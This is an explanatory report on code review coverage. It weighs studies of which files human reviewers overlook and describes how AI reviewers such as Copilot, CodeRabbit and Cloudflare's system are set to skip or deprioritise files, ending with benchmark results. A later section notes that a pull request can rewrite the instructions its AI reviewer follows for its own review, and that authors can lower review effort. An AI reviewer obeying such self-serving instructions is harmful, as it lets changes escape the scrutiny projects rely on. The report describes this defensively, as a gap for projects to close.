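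A reviewer's capacity seems unlikely to produce such a deep dip at one size. A few projects with many routine ten-file changes could produce it, for example if a script updates the same files for each release. Separate results for each project would show whether this had happened. The rate for very small changes may be high because many of them are bug fixes, and a file that has just needed one fix may well need another, however carefully someone reviewed the first. The researchers found similar patterns when they kept only program code, so other types of file are not the whole explanation.

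In the same data, files with the bug label had been slightly more likely to get comments. Among files with comments, those with the bug label had about 6% more. This doesn't mean that comments are useless, because reviewers probably comment more on difficult code, which is also more likely to break. Their comments could prevent several bugs in a difficult file and still leave it with more bugs than an easy file that nobody discussed.

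A reviewer's comment can even cause a file to be labelled as having carried a hidden bug, because the label also applies when the reviewer notices a problem and the author agrees to fix it in a separate pull request. Other comments are about naming or formatting and have nothing to do with bugs. A fair test of whether comments prevent bugs would compare files of similar difficulty, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for complexity or for how often a file changes.

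### Missed security defects in Chromium OS

A smaller study, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021), has a better measure of failure. It compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. The project requires review of every change.

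To find the successes, the researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for words associated with security and read the promising ones by hand. They found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a defect. For the failures, they started from 239 security defects that the project had later fixed, and traced the corrected lines back to the 374 changes that had introduced them. Reviewers had approved all 374. This is a case-control design, common in medicine, in which researchers start with the outcome and look back for differences. It can't show how often reviewers miss security defects, because the sizes of the two groups depend on how the researchers collected them.

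The number of directories (folders) a change touched was the strongest of the 12 predictors in their statistical model. Its odds ratio was 0.76, which the researchers interpret as about a quarter lower odds of catching the defect for each additional directory. They left the numbers of files and lines out of the model because both correlated closely with the number of directories. The finding therefore applies to large, spread-out changes in general and is no reason to count directories rather than files or lines.

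Several other results bear on who should review a change:

- Reviewers who had taken part in more of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it.
- Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch one. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, haste or a lack of security knowledge as possible reasons.
- The number of reviewers made no clear difference (p = 0.67).
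- The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high in changes meant to fix a bug, perhaps because reviewers approached them with more suspicion.

The result on the number of reviewers suggests that adding an AI reviewer helps if it contributes knowledge or care that the existing reviewers lack, and that simply adding another reviewer may not help.

Each additional comment on a file was associated with about 2% lower odds that the review had caught the defect. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern using a very different measure of failure, so faulty bug labels are less likely to be the explanation. Difficult code is still a plausible cause in both studies.

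The type of defect also mattered. Reviewers usually caught defects visible in a few lines, such as a call to a function known to be dangerous, but usually missed those that could be found only by running the program or understanding code elsewhere. Size might therefore matter partly because a reviewer of a spread-out change has to work out more connections between distant pieces of code. An AI reviewer that can search the whole project may have an advantage if it follows those connections beyond the diff.

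The two groups of reviews came from different sources, which weakens the comparison. The caught defects were found by searching for security words that reviewers had used, including the names of several dangerous functions. All 53 defects involving dangerous functions were in the caught group, but the search was particularly good at finding such catches. The missed defects came from the project's bug tracker, so someone had considered them worth reporting and fixing. Tracing faulty lines back may also favour large changes, because they are the source of more lines. The researchers checked every traced change by hand, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The link between size and missed defects is the most relevant evidence here on security, but it comes from one project and is probably less precise than the odds ratio suggests.

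### The advice to keep changes small

Advice on size is much older than these studies. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, Teleki and Brown, 2006) reports that Fagan's 1976 inspection procedure at IBM covered up to 250 lines at a time. The limit people now quote most often, 200 to 400 lines, comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes a study in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. The developers used a tool made by Smart Bear Software, which also analysed the results. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. The article concludes that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and derives a limit of one hour per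 session from the size and speed limits.

The measure counts the defects reviewers found, not the ones they missed. Suppose a reviewer finds two defects in a 100-line change and two in a 1,000-line change. The rate falls from 20 defects per 1,000 lines to two. The reviewer may have missed 18 defects in the larger change, or that change may have been mostly simple edits with only two defects. Reviews in the study averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times its own recommended maximum, so some must have been very large. These may well have contained a different kind of code.

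Another result from Cisco shows that the rate of defects found is an ambiguous measure. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear concluded that authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes. Its analysts read 300 of these reviews and reported that the reviewers had still been thinking critically. They may be right, but then the same low rate is attributed to careful authors in one part of the study and to inattentive reviewers in another. The article doesn't describe a similar check of the large reviews.

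The rule has nevertheless become standard teaching. *Modern Code Review*, a recent course text, cites the 2006 study for the claim that effectiveness "drops precipitously" beyond 200 to 400 lines. It also cites newer research in which pull requests of that size accounted for 66% to 75% of all defects detected. That share depends on how much code developers submit in changes of each size, so it can't show the size at which reviewers start to miss more defects.

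Google's guidance is looser and easier to defend. *Small CLs* (a CL, or changelist, is the company's term for a change) says 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but leaves the decision to the reviewer. A 200-line change may be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. The guide mainly requires that a change do one self-contained thing, and it asks authors to include the related tests. The figures for separate test changes suggest that splitting those tests off might bring them more comments, but the reviewer would then see the code without its tests.

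The evidence supports keeping changes small as a habit, but it doesn't support any exact limit. If two files in the shop's ten-file change received comments, each file had a 20% chance of receiving one. Under Rahman and colleagues' model, splitting the change into two changes of five files would raise that chance to about 28%, which adds less than one commented file across the ten. This estimate assumes that size itself causes the difference, so the real gain could be smaller.

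A size limit also helps against deliberate harm. Authors decide how large their changes are, and an attacker, unlike an honest author, has a reason to make a change hard to review. Google lets reviewers reject a change purely because it is too large. A reviewer can apply that rule before reading any code and without suspecting anyone, although it doesn't stop small harmful edits.

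## What experiments and surveys show about human reviewers

Experiments have varied where the same defect appears in the file list, and whether reviewers start with the tests, read a colleague's comment or are asked to look for security problems. Each of these changed what reviewers found, but only for some types of defect.

### The same defects in first and last place

Fregnan and colleagues wrote a code change containing five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and put one defect in each of two files. One file had a faulty discount rule, a corner-case defect in which the code goes wrong for a value at the edge of a range. The other was missing a "break" statement. The two files were almost equally long and did not depend on each other.

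The researchers randomly assigned the 106 participants to one of two file orders. For 56 of them, the corner-case file came first and the missing-break file last. For the other 50, these two files were swapped. The researchers set the order by renaming the files, so the list stayed alphabetical, as in ordinary review tools. They asked participants to review as they normally would and did not mention the defects.

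| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the corner-case difference (p = 0.011), but could easily explain the missing-break difference (p = 0.346).

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when its file came last (0.56) than when it came first (1.55). Two later papers treat this figure as a change in probability. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, write that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely to be detected", and Rahman and colleagues repeat the figure in their study of later bug fixes. The probability of finding the corner-case defect was actually 69% higher in first place, so 64% is close only by coincidence. *Breaking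 the Alphabet* also reports that developers were 64% less likely to find defects in the last file, but the actual drop was 41%. More seriously, both papers apply the result to bugs in general, although the effect was clear for only one of the two defects.

Familiar patterns may be less sensitive to position than defects that require careful reading, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Participants found both the missing break and the corner case more often when the defect came first. For the missing break, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was about 0.7 to 3.1. That range includes the corner case's odds ratio of 2.75, so the missing break may have been just as sensitive to position. Across both defects, participants found 60 of the 106 placed first and 42 of the 106 placed last.

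The screen times support a general effect. Participants in both groups kept the first file on screen longer than the last, whichever defect it contained.

Afterwards, 77 of the 106 participants said that position had not affected whether they found the corner-case defect. A drop of 25 percentage points means that position decided the outcome for at least a quarter of people, but the other three quarters could have been right to answer no. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe and what happened, but these answers don't clearly show one. A reviewer also can't know what they would have found in a different order.

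Most of the 372 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, and the researchers also removed those who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The results therefore describe fairly committed reviewers reading about 250 lines. The gap could be larger in everyday work, where some reviewers are less committed and some changes are much longer, but the experiment didn't test this.

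### Attention and memory

Fregnan and colleagues offer two explanations from psychology. The first is attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, which psychologists have used to explain why people tend to remember best what they see first. The second is working memory, the limited store that holds information while someone is using it, such as what a function should do while they read its code. A reviewer may use much of this capacity on the early files and have less left for the later ones.

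*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides the best evidence on memory. It describes an experiment in which 50 participants, mostly professional developers, each reviewed one small and two larger changes. People with more working memory were better at finding delocalized defects, which a reviewer can recognize only by comparing separate parts of the code. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects. Participants also did significantly better on small changes, according to a summary in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

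This fits the record from Chromium OS, where reviewers usually missed security defects that required an understanding of code elsewhere. It explains the corner-case result less well, because the documentation that contradicted the faulty discount rule was directly above it in the same file. Attention decrement or impatience seems at least as likely an explanation. A reviewer near the end of the list might skip the documentation, and the code alone looks fine. One participant who missed the defect said they hadn't read the documentation carefully enough and that nothing in the code was "obviously wrong".

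The experiment did not measure working memory, so it can't settle the question. A follow-up could measure each participant's working memory capacity and test whether the gap between first and last place is smaller for people with more capacity.

Both explanations also assume that people read from the top. Slides by Bacchelli (2022) summarize an earlier study in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list. So many reviewers don't read the last file in the list last. If reading order is what matters, results based on list position probably understate the effect of reading order.

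The right remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers tire, a second reviewer could start at the bottom of the list. If they can't hold enough of the code in memory, smaller changes would help, and so would a tool that shows related code together. An AI reviewer might help in either case, by checking the end of the list or by pointing out connections between distant files. Eye-tracking experiments suggest a simpler remedy, which is to read through all the code before examining the details. In a 2012 replication, participants who spent longer on this first reading found the defect faster.

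Baum and colleagues also tested a theory that reviewers work better when a tool shows related parts of a change next to each other. They found no substantial evidence that order affected mental load or performance. This is compatible with the corner-case result, because the theory concerns which parts belong together, not which file comes first. With 50 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

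### Reading the tests first

Most reviewers start with production code. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, tried the opposite order, with tests first. They took two changes from the open-source project JPacman and made sure they contained nine bugs and five maintainability issues in total. A maintainability issue, such as a misleading name, doesn't stop the program working but makes it harder to understand or change.

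Each of the 92 participants reviewed one or two changes in one of three conditions. Some saw the tests first, some saw the production code first, and some saw only the production code. Those who had both could switch between them as often as they liked.

| Average share found | Tests first | Production first | Production only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
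| Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |

Compared with reviewers who started with the production code, those who started with the tests found more than twice as large a share of the test bugs but fewer than half as many maintainability issues in the production code. Only these two differences were statistically significant. Reviews took about seven minutes in either order, so reviewers seem to have redistributed their attention without adding much to it.

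Sun and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing no significant effect on the overall quality and quantity of comments. Their summary omits the shift between production and test files, which is the most useful result for anyone worried about neglected tests. The shift looks beneficial, since a missed bug generally does more harm than a misleading name. But the share of production bugs found fell from 33% to 28%, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop.

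The group that saw only production code had no tests to read, which left more time for the production code, yet they found no more of its bugs than the other groups. They finished about a minute sooner instead. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention to divide among files. If this result is typical, taking files off a reviewer's list, for example because an AI reviewer covers them, won't by itself make the reviewer read the rest more effectively.

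The researchers also surveyed 103 developers. Only 18% always or almost always started with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important, and one would "rather have a carefully reviewed production file with sloppy test than vice versa". These reviewers deliberately read tests lightly to save their limited energy for production code. Another 15 said they follow the order in the review tool, so listing tests first might change their habits without anyone having to persuade them. Two interviewees kept to the tool's order because jumping between files makes it easier to skip one by accident.

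### A comment that names a defect

Reviewers usually see each other's comments immediately. Someone who has just read about one type of bug might look for more of the same and miss other types. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested this with 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, both of which contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. About half saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

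In the first change, both bugs could make a function crash if other code passed it an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect the other code to prevent it. Thirteen of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the second change, both were corner-case bugs, which reviewers normally look for. The comment made no clear difference to whether reviewers found the second one, as 10 of 22 found it after seeing the comment and 8 of 25 found it without the comment (p = 0.344).

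The comment therefore seems to have helped by reminding people of a check they would otherwise have left out. If it had made them more careful in general, it should also have helped them find the remaining bug in each change, but it didn't.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The reminder effect is well supported for the crash bug, though its size is very uncertain because the groups were small. The evidence against distraction is weaker. In the first change, 14 of 21 people who saw the comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 14 of 17 who didn't see it. In the second change, the figures were 13 of 22 and 16 of 25. Chance could explain both differences, but both point towards distraction, and the first is about 15 percentage points. The researchers argue that a larger sample would have shown only a trivial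 effect, which is hard to justify from a comparison of 38 people.

The earlier comment was also correct and appeared to come from another developer. Experiments in which people see an AI's comments test a different situation, because those comments can be wrong and reviewers may trust them more or less than a colleague's.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. Many of those who missed it found it after the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability. There was no comparison group, so a second look might have helped even without the hint.

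In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 participants to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file as part of an error message, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One got no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this change.

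| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the tailored checklist and MD5, but its count of 28 people out of 41 is 68%.)

About 72% of the instructed reviewers found at least one vulnerability, compared with 24% of the uninstructed reviewers. Instructed reviewers were therefore three times as likely to find one, which is a very large effect for a few sentences of instruction. The paper's headline figure of eight times is also an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

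Participants' explanations suggest that attention was much of the problem. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture". Three thought security was not their job in this review. For the MD5 problem, the most common reason was lack of knowledge, which an instruction can't supply. More than a third of the people who got only the instruction still missed that problem.

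The checklists had no measurable additional effect, although both contained items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Some participants ignored the checklist or used it only after their review. One participant also believed that MD5 was a good choice, and a question about password protection is little help to someone who thinks that. Another experiment at the University of Zurich, with 70 participants, found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the research magazine Horizons. The two results may be compatible, because Braz and colleagues compared checklists with an instruction that already directed people to the right subject. A checklist may help more when reviewers have no such direction.

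In an experiment, a request to look for security issues strongly suggests that there are some. A standing request on every pull request, most of them harmless, would probably have much less effect. The researchers in the security experiment also removed other defects from the code as far as they could, so their results can't show whether reviewers focusing on security would have missed them. Reviewers in the JPacman experiment found fewer maintainability issues in production code when they read the tests first, and a focus on security might similarly lead reviewers to miss other defects.

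Even so, the result gives a useful baseline for judging AI reviewers. If a project adds one and then catches more vulnerabilities, it might have achieved part of that improvement by asking its human reviewers to look for them. A fair evaluation would therefore include a comparison group of people who had been asked to do so. It would also need harder cases, since both vulnerabilities here were ordinary mistakes in plain view that nobody had tried to disguise.

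### What developers report about file order

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers from 182 open-source projects for *Breaking the Alphabet*. They emailed 6,157 contributors and encouraged them to share the survey. Among the 1,069 developers with reported ratings of alphabetical order, 109 (10.2%) called it optimal, 576 called it suboptimal and 384 were neutral. Those who followed it rated it no higher than those who didn't. Its defenders mostly valued being able to predict a file's position.

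The survey also asked respondents whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs. The paper reports that 63.9% were concerned or uncertain, but that figure combines about 8% who answered yes with about 56% who answered "maybe". "Maybe" is a sensible answer, because reviewers often never learn that they missed a bug, but it is weak evidence that file order hides bugs.

In the paper's results, 57.6% of developers said they review files in an order other than alphabetical. The abstract also wrongly gives this figure as the share who report more context switching and fatigue because of alphabetical order. Of the 1,076 written explanations that the researchers sorted by theme, 101 were about fatigue and uneven attention.

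The remaining 42.4% said they follow the alphabetical list. Bouraffa and colleagues found that comments followed that order in 55.4% of reviews, which suggests people may depart from it less than they think. The comparison is rough, because comments can fall in list order by chance and the two studies covered different people.

Surveys like this are good evidence about what reviewers want and why they read as they do. About 41% of respondents said they rearrange files in their heads or with other tools. Some admitted to skipping, including one who wrote, "I just skip if I get too tired". But people may misremember their habits or describe the ones they think they should have, and those with strong opinions about file order were probably more likely to respond.

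A survey also can't show whether the order developers prefer would help them find more bugs. The most popular request was to sort files by how they depend on each other, followed by grouping them by module or purpose. Both resemble the idea that Baum and colleagues tested without finding a clear benefit. The researchers estimated that about 66% of respondents wanted to be able to customize the order, but only 19% definitely expected to give better feedback if they could.

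## What AI reviewers are set to read

Developers skip files because they are tired, short of time or unfamiliar with the language. An AI reviewer can miss the same files because its vendor or the project has set it not to read them. Vendors document many of these settings, so anyone can check this part of the reviewer's coverage without testing the model.

In GitHub's Copilot code review, path filters first remove some of the changed files, and no later step restores them. Until August 2026, a size limit could then exclude the whole change from review. Other settings determine how much effort the review gets and how much surrounding code the model can see, and the project's instructions specify what it should comment on.

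### Path filters

GitHub's page *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists dependency management files (including lockfiles), logs, SVG images, and files in folders that usually hold outside packages or generated code. If a pull request contains such a file, Copilot "will not consider the file when carrying out the review".

GitHub's examples of files that Copilot doesn't review include lockfiles and other files generated by tools. They also include many files that people write by hand, such as build specifications for several languages and settings for compilers and test tools. Whether Copilot reads a build specification depends on which build tool the project uses. If the project's build files are on the list, Copilot inherits the gap left by human reviewers. Workflow files are not among the examples, though GitHub doesn't present the list as complete.

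In the online shop's ten-file change, Copilot would skip the lockfile. It would also skip the generated file if that file is in one of the expected folders, and it might skip the build specification. It might therefore read only seven of the ten files.

A file's name and folder are a rough guide to how it was made. One of GitHub's folder rules would have removed two kinds of source code along with compiled programs, so GitHub had to exempt that code.

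Administrators can keep more files from Copilot through a setting called content exclusion. GitHub extended it to code review in June 2026, and its documentation confirms that Copilot doesn't review excluded files. The setting can protect confidential code, but a harmful change to that code may also do serious damage, so a person has to review it. Only administrators and owners can configure exclusions, and GitHub's audit log records each change and the resulting list, so a company can see who excluded which files.

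Other products have different defaults. CodeRabbit also skips lockfiles and generated code, but a project can override its default rules, and each review lists the files they excluded, so a human reviewer can see which files still need reading. CodeAnt AI reviews every file by default, except those the project has told its version-control system to ignore. Gemini Code Assist's ignore list starts out empty, according to Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub*. But by default it doesn't post comments it rates as low severity, so a file without comments may still have minor problems that it detected.

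These products do much the same job, so long default exclusions are a choice rather than a technical necessity. Projects can also create their own gaps. CodeAnt AI's documentation gives excluding test files as an example of a useful filter, and a project that did this would reproduce human reviewers' neglect of tests.

Filters are also easy to get wrong. CodeAnt AI warns that some common kinds of pattern silently fail to match, and CodeRabbit describes two reasonable-looking rules that together exclude every file. Developers can catch such errors by opening a trial pull request with one harmless mistake in each kind of file and checking which mistakes the reviewer comments on.

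### Size, cost and timing

Copilot used to refuse pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines, but GitHub (2026) announced in August that this limit no longer applies. People comment on a smaller share of files as a change grows, whereas Copilot reviewed none of a change that exceeded the limit. Copilot now reviews very large changes, but it may not give each file as much attention as it would in a small change.

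Spending figures roughly indicate how attention varies with the size of a change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system the internet services company built for its own engineers. It completed 131,246 reviews in about a month. The median review in its most thorough tier cost $1.47, and only 1% cost more than $5.05. That tier includes everything from changes of just over 100 lines to the largest rewrites. The biggest changes were almost certainly more than three or four times the size of the typical one, so the system probably spent less per line on them. Part of the difference may be harmless, because every review has some fixed costs and large changes often repeat the same edit. Cloudflare also gives most of its specialist agents five minutes each and the whole group 25 minutes, regardless of the change's size.

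A spending limit can prevent a review. GitHub blocks Copilot reviews when the user or organization paying for them has reached its limit. Anthropic's review service costs $15 to $25 per review on average and, according to its documentation, *Code Review*, posts a notice on the pull request when a monthly cap stops a review. If a review crashes or times out, the service reports a neutral result, which doesn't block the merge. A project that relies on AI review needs its own rule that a change isn't ready until its review is complete.

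When Copilot reviews pull requests automatically, it reads each one only once by default, according to GitHub's main documentation page. It reads later versions only if the project has turned on reviews for every update or someone asks for another review. If Copilot's approval counts towards the required number of approvals, new commits cancel it. If Copilot has only commented, its comments stay on the page, and a human reviewer could easily assume that they apply to the final version.

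GitHub's August update also extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, if the organization allows reviews for people without a Copilot license. Many dependency updates come from one such bot, Dependabot, but the path filters exclude dependency management files, so Copilot has nothing to read when an update changes only those files.

### Ranking by judged risk

A reviewer can also read changes that seem riskier more thoroughly than others. In early 2025, a user complained in a thread on GitHub's forum, *Github Copilot code review doesn't review most files*, that Copilot had reviewed only five of 15 changed files. The others were source code, and Copilot's stated reason for skipping them was "Evaluated as low risk". Another user suspected that the count was wrong, because a review that reported reading one of two files had described changes in both. The thread is weak evidence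 about how often Copilot skipped source code, but it shows that users couldn't easily tell.

According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot's review effort is set for the whole pull request. "Lite" looks for common problems, while "Balanced", the default, uses a model that reasons at greater length. GitHub recommends Balanced for security-sensitive code. If nobody chooses a level for a new pull request, the author's personal setting overrides the repository's. This is convenient for honest authors, but it gives authors some control over how thoroughly their own work is reviewed. Copilot's overview comment includes the level used, so a human reviewer can check it and ask for a more thorough review.

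Cloudflare has published its ranking rule in simplified form. The rule uses the size of the change and the names of its files.

| Tier | Changes covered | Agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or with a security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

About 19% of reviews were in the trivial tier, where one general reviewer reads the change and a coordinating agent, running on a cheaper model than usual, assesses the findings. That is enough for typos in documentation. Large changes should probably get more effort, as the record from Chromium OS suggests.

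But a change's line count is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In the shop's workflow file, a one-line edit could give an automated job access to credentials it didn't have before. To account for this, Cloudflare gives a full review to any change that touches a file whose path sounds related to security, and it prefers to review too much rather than too little. This still depends on someone recognizing in advance which names matter. A project could instead rank files by what they can affect, which would put even short edits to workflow files and build specifications near the top. It could also send a random sample of its trivial changes for full review to find out what the quick pass misses.

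### The surrounding code

Many defects can't be seen in the diff. To search the wider project, Copilot relies on automated jobs that GitHub runs. If those jobs fail, or if the organization has turned off the machines they normally run on and supplied none of its own, Copilot still posts a review but without the wider context. Two pull requests can therefore both have a Copilot review even though Copilot could search beyond the changed lines for only one of them.

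Each of Cloudflare's agents opens only the changed files relevant to its specialty. This saves money and keeps each agent's task small, but it also means that the security agent may never open a file that the performance agent has read. Cloudflare also acknowledges that an agent can point out when a change alters how other programs must communicate with the one under review, but can't confirm that all of those programs have been updated.

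Exclusions reduce the reviewer's context as well. If a setting in an excluded file determines how the production code behaves, the reviewer has to guess at that behavior. CodeRabbit's filters also affect which files it copies from the project before a review, but the matching rules are slightly different, so its analysis tools may run on a different set of files from the one under review.

### The project's instructions

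GitHub's example of a folder-specific instruction for Copilot is to pay special attention to accessibility in the code for a website's pages. A project could also use such instructions to request a stricter review of its workflow files.

Until June 2026, Copilot read only the first 4,000 characters of an instruction file, so any rule after that point had no effect. GitHub has removed the limit, but its *Unlocking the full power of Copilot code review* warns that files of more than about 1,000 lines can make Copilot's behavior inconsistent. Anthropic likewise advises that long instructions dilute the rules that matter most. Adding a rule for every neglected kind of file could therefore weaken the existing rules.

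Many instructions are meant to reduce the number of comments. Supabase's *Copilot Code Review Instructions* (2026), written for the database company's main project, tell Copilot to comment only when it is more than 85% confident. The stated reason is that the team acts on fewer than 20% of Copilot's default suggestions. That figure comes without a measurement method, in a text meant to make a model more selective, but the complaint is common. Cloudflare tells its security agent not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, because developers learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many of them.

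These limits affect what the reviewer reports and can create a gap even in files it reads carefully. Anthropic's service, for example, looks by default for bugs that would break production and doesn't report missing tests. Such a reviewer might read every test file in a change and still not report behavior that the tests don't check.

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot to read its instructions from the version of a project under review instead of the version already accepted. Developers can now try out new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can also alter the instructions for its own review. Copilot also now reads more kinds of instruction file, including some written for other companies' AI tools, so there are more files to protect. Projects can name a code owner for all of these files and require that person's approval for any change to them. A pull request can't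 alter content exclusions, because administrators keep them in the project's settings rather than in its files.

### When an automatic check can replace reading

Vendors and projects exclude files because reading them costs money, comments on them are mostly noise, or nobody wrote them by hand. All three reasons apply to compiled output, which can run to many thousands of lines that no developer would correct directly. A harmful edit there could go unseen. The best argument for excluding files despite this risk is that a machine can check some of them more reliably than any reader could.

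GitHub's *CodeQL Action*, a tool that runs the company's security analysis in automated jobs, works this way. Its developers write in TypeScript, which a compiler converts to JavaScript. According to GitHub's *Contributing* guide for the project, users run the code from the repository without a build step, so the repository has to contain the compiled files as well as the source. An automated job fails if the compiled files in a pull request are out of date. The project's instructions for Copilot therefore exclude the compiled files from review.

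For this purpose the job is better than a reader. If it recompiles the source and compares every character of the output with the submitted compiled code, it finds a single altered line among thousands, regardless of how tired anyone is or where the file comes in the list. Reading the compiled code as well would add very little.

The check can replace a reader only if the compiler produces the same output each time. Otherwise, developers will see failures caused by harmless differences and learn to ignore them. The project must also refuse to merge a change when the check fails, and someone must read whatever the check relies on, including the source, the compiler settings and the workflow file that defines the job. A passing result would mean nothing if a change could weaken the job unnoticed. Human reviewers already tend to neglect some of these files, so some of the time saved by not reading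 compiled output needs to go to reading them.

Two other exclusions in the same instructions have less support. Copilot is to review the templates for some of the project's workflow files but skip the files generated from them. That is sensible if a job confirms that the two match, but the instructions mention such a job only for the compiled code. In pull requests that prepare a release, Copilot is to review only two files and treat everything else as mechanical. It is to identify these pull requests by naming conventions, which show what a change is supposed to be but not what it contains. A job could check that a release contains only changes the project has already reviewed, plus the expected version numbers.

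Copilot is told to read two files in a release, one of which is the hand-written list of packages. GitHub's main documentation page gives that type of file as an example of what Copilot excludes. If the exclusion applies here, the instruction has no effect, and the project's developers may wrongly believe that Copilot reads the file.

### Which exclusions have a check

GitHub's default exclusions apply even when a project has no other check on the excluded files. The table lists checks a project could use for the main kinds of excluded file, and what a reader would still need to review after each one.

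| Kind of file | Automatic check | Left for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled or generated code | Produce it again and compare | The source, the generator and its settings |
| Copies of outside packages | Compare with the publisher's release | Whether the release itself is safe |
| Lockfiles | Confirm that they match the list of wanted packages and that downloads are unaltered | Whether the new versions are safe |
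| Logs | Reject them | Very little |
| SVG images | Remove everything except drawing instructions | Whether the picture is right |
| Hand-written build specifications and tool settings | Run the build and the tests | What else the edit does |

The check for generated code comes closest to a full substitute. Some projects can avoid needing it by not storing generated files. Octopus, another AI reviewer, automatically requests changes when a pull request includes build output or copied packages, and it looks for them before applying the project's ignore rules. Keeping generated files out wouldn't work for the CodeQL Action, whose users need the compiled files.

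A file that looks generated may also need review. Database migrations are scripts that change how a database is organized, and the tools that create them often mark them as generated. Cloudflare's filter removes files with such marks but keeps migrations, because a mistake in one can affect the stored data. In an example from Octopus, the AI reviewer ignores migrations and a person reviews them. Either arrangement works, though the second depends on the person actually reading the migrations.

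For lockfiles and copied packages, the checks can show only that the project will install exactly the code its publisher released, not that the code is harmless. A scan for known vulnerabilities won't catch a new one. An AI reviewer could do more by reading what changed between the package's old and new versions, which would be far more useful than reading the lockfile. Since July, Copilot's setup options have let a project install its packages before a review, so the new version's code could be available, but Copilot still excludes the file that records the update by default.

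The case for excluding files from AI review is weakest for build specifications and tool settings. As Qt's build maintainer warned, a successful build gives only limited assurance. People write these files by hand, and they are usually short, so neither cost nor volume is much of a reason to skip them. A project whose AI reviewer excludes them can name a code owner for them, or use a second reviewer whose filters it can change.

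## How AI reviewers do on changes with known problems

Researchers test AI reviewers on changes with known problems and count how many they find. In most of the 2026 tests, the best reviewers found between a fifth and a third of the known problems. These scores are hard to use as evidence about uneven attention, because many tests take their list of problems from human review comments, which leaves out any problems people overlooked.

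### How a test works

A test needs a change, a list of known problems (the answer key) and a rule for deciding when a reviewer has found one. For the online shop's pull request, the only problem in the key might be that the discount code wrongly counts a customer's first order. A comment that explains this mistake is a hit, but a comment on the same line about a variable's name is not.

Two people can describe the same problem in very different words, so researchers usually have another language model decide whether a reviewer found the known problem. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three developers on 60 reviews. The model agreed with the majority of the developers on 71.7% of the reviews, and the developers often disagreed among themselves. When three different models judged the same reviews, their scores differed, but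 they mostly ranked the reviewers in the same order. A single judge's comparisons between reviewers are therefore more reliable than its scores.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead uses automated tests derived from human comments on 184 pull requests. A coding agent revises each change using the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes. Claude Code passed 32.1% of these tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. The human comments score 100% because the tests came from them. This method makes the rule for counting a hit more objective, but the score also depends on the coding agent's skill.

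### What the answer key leaves out

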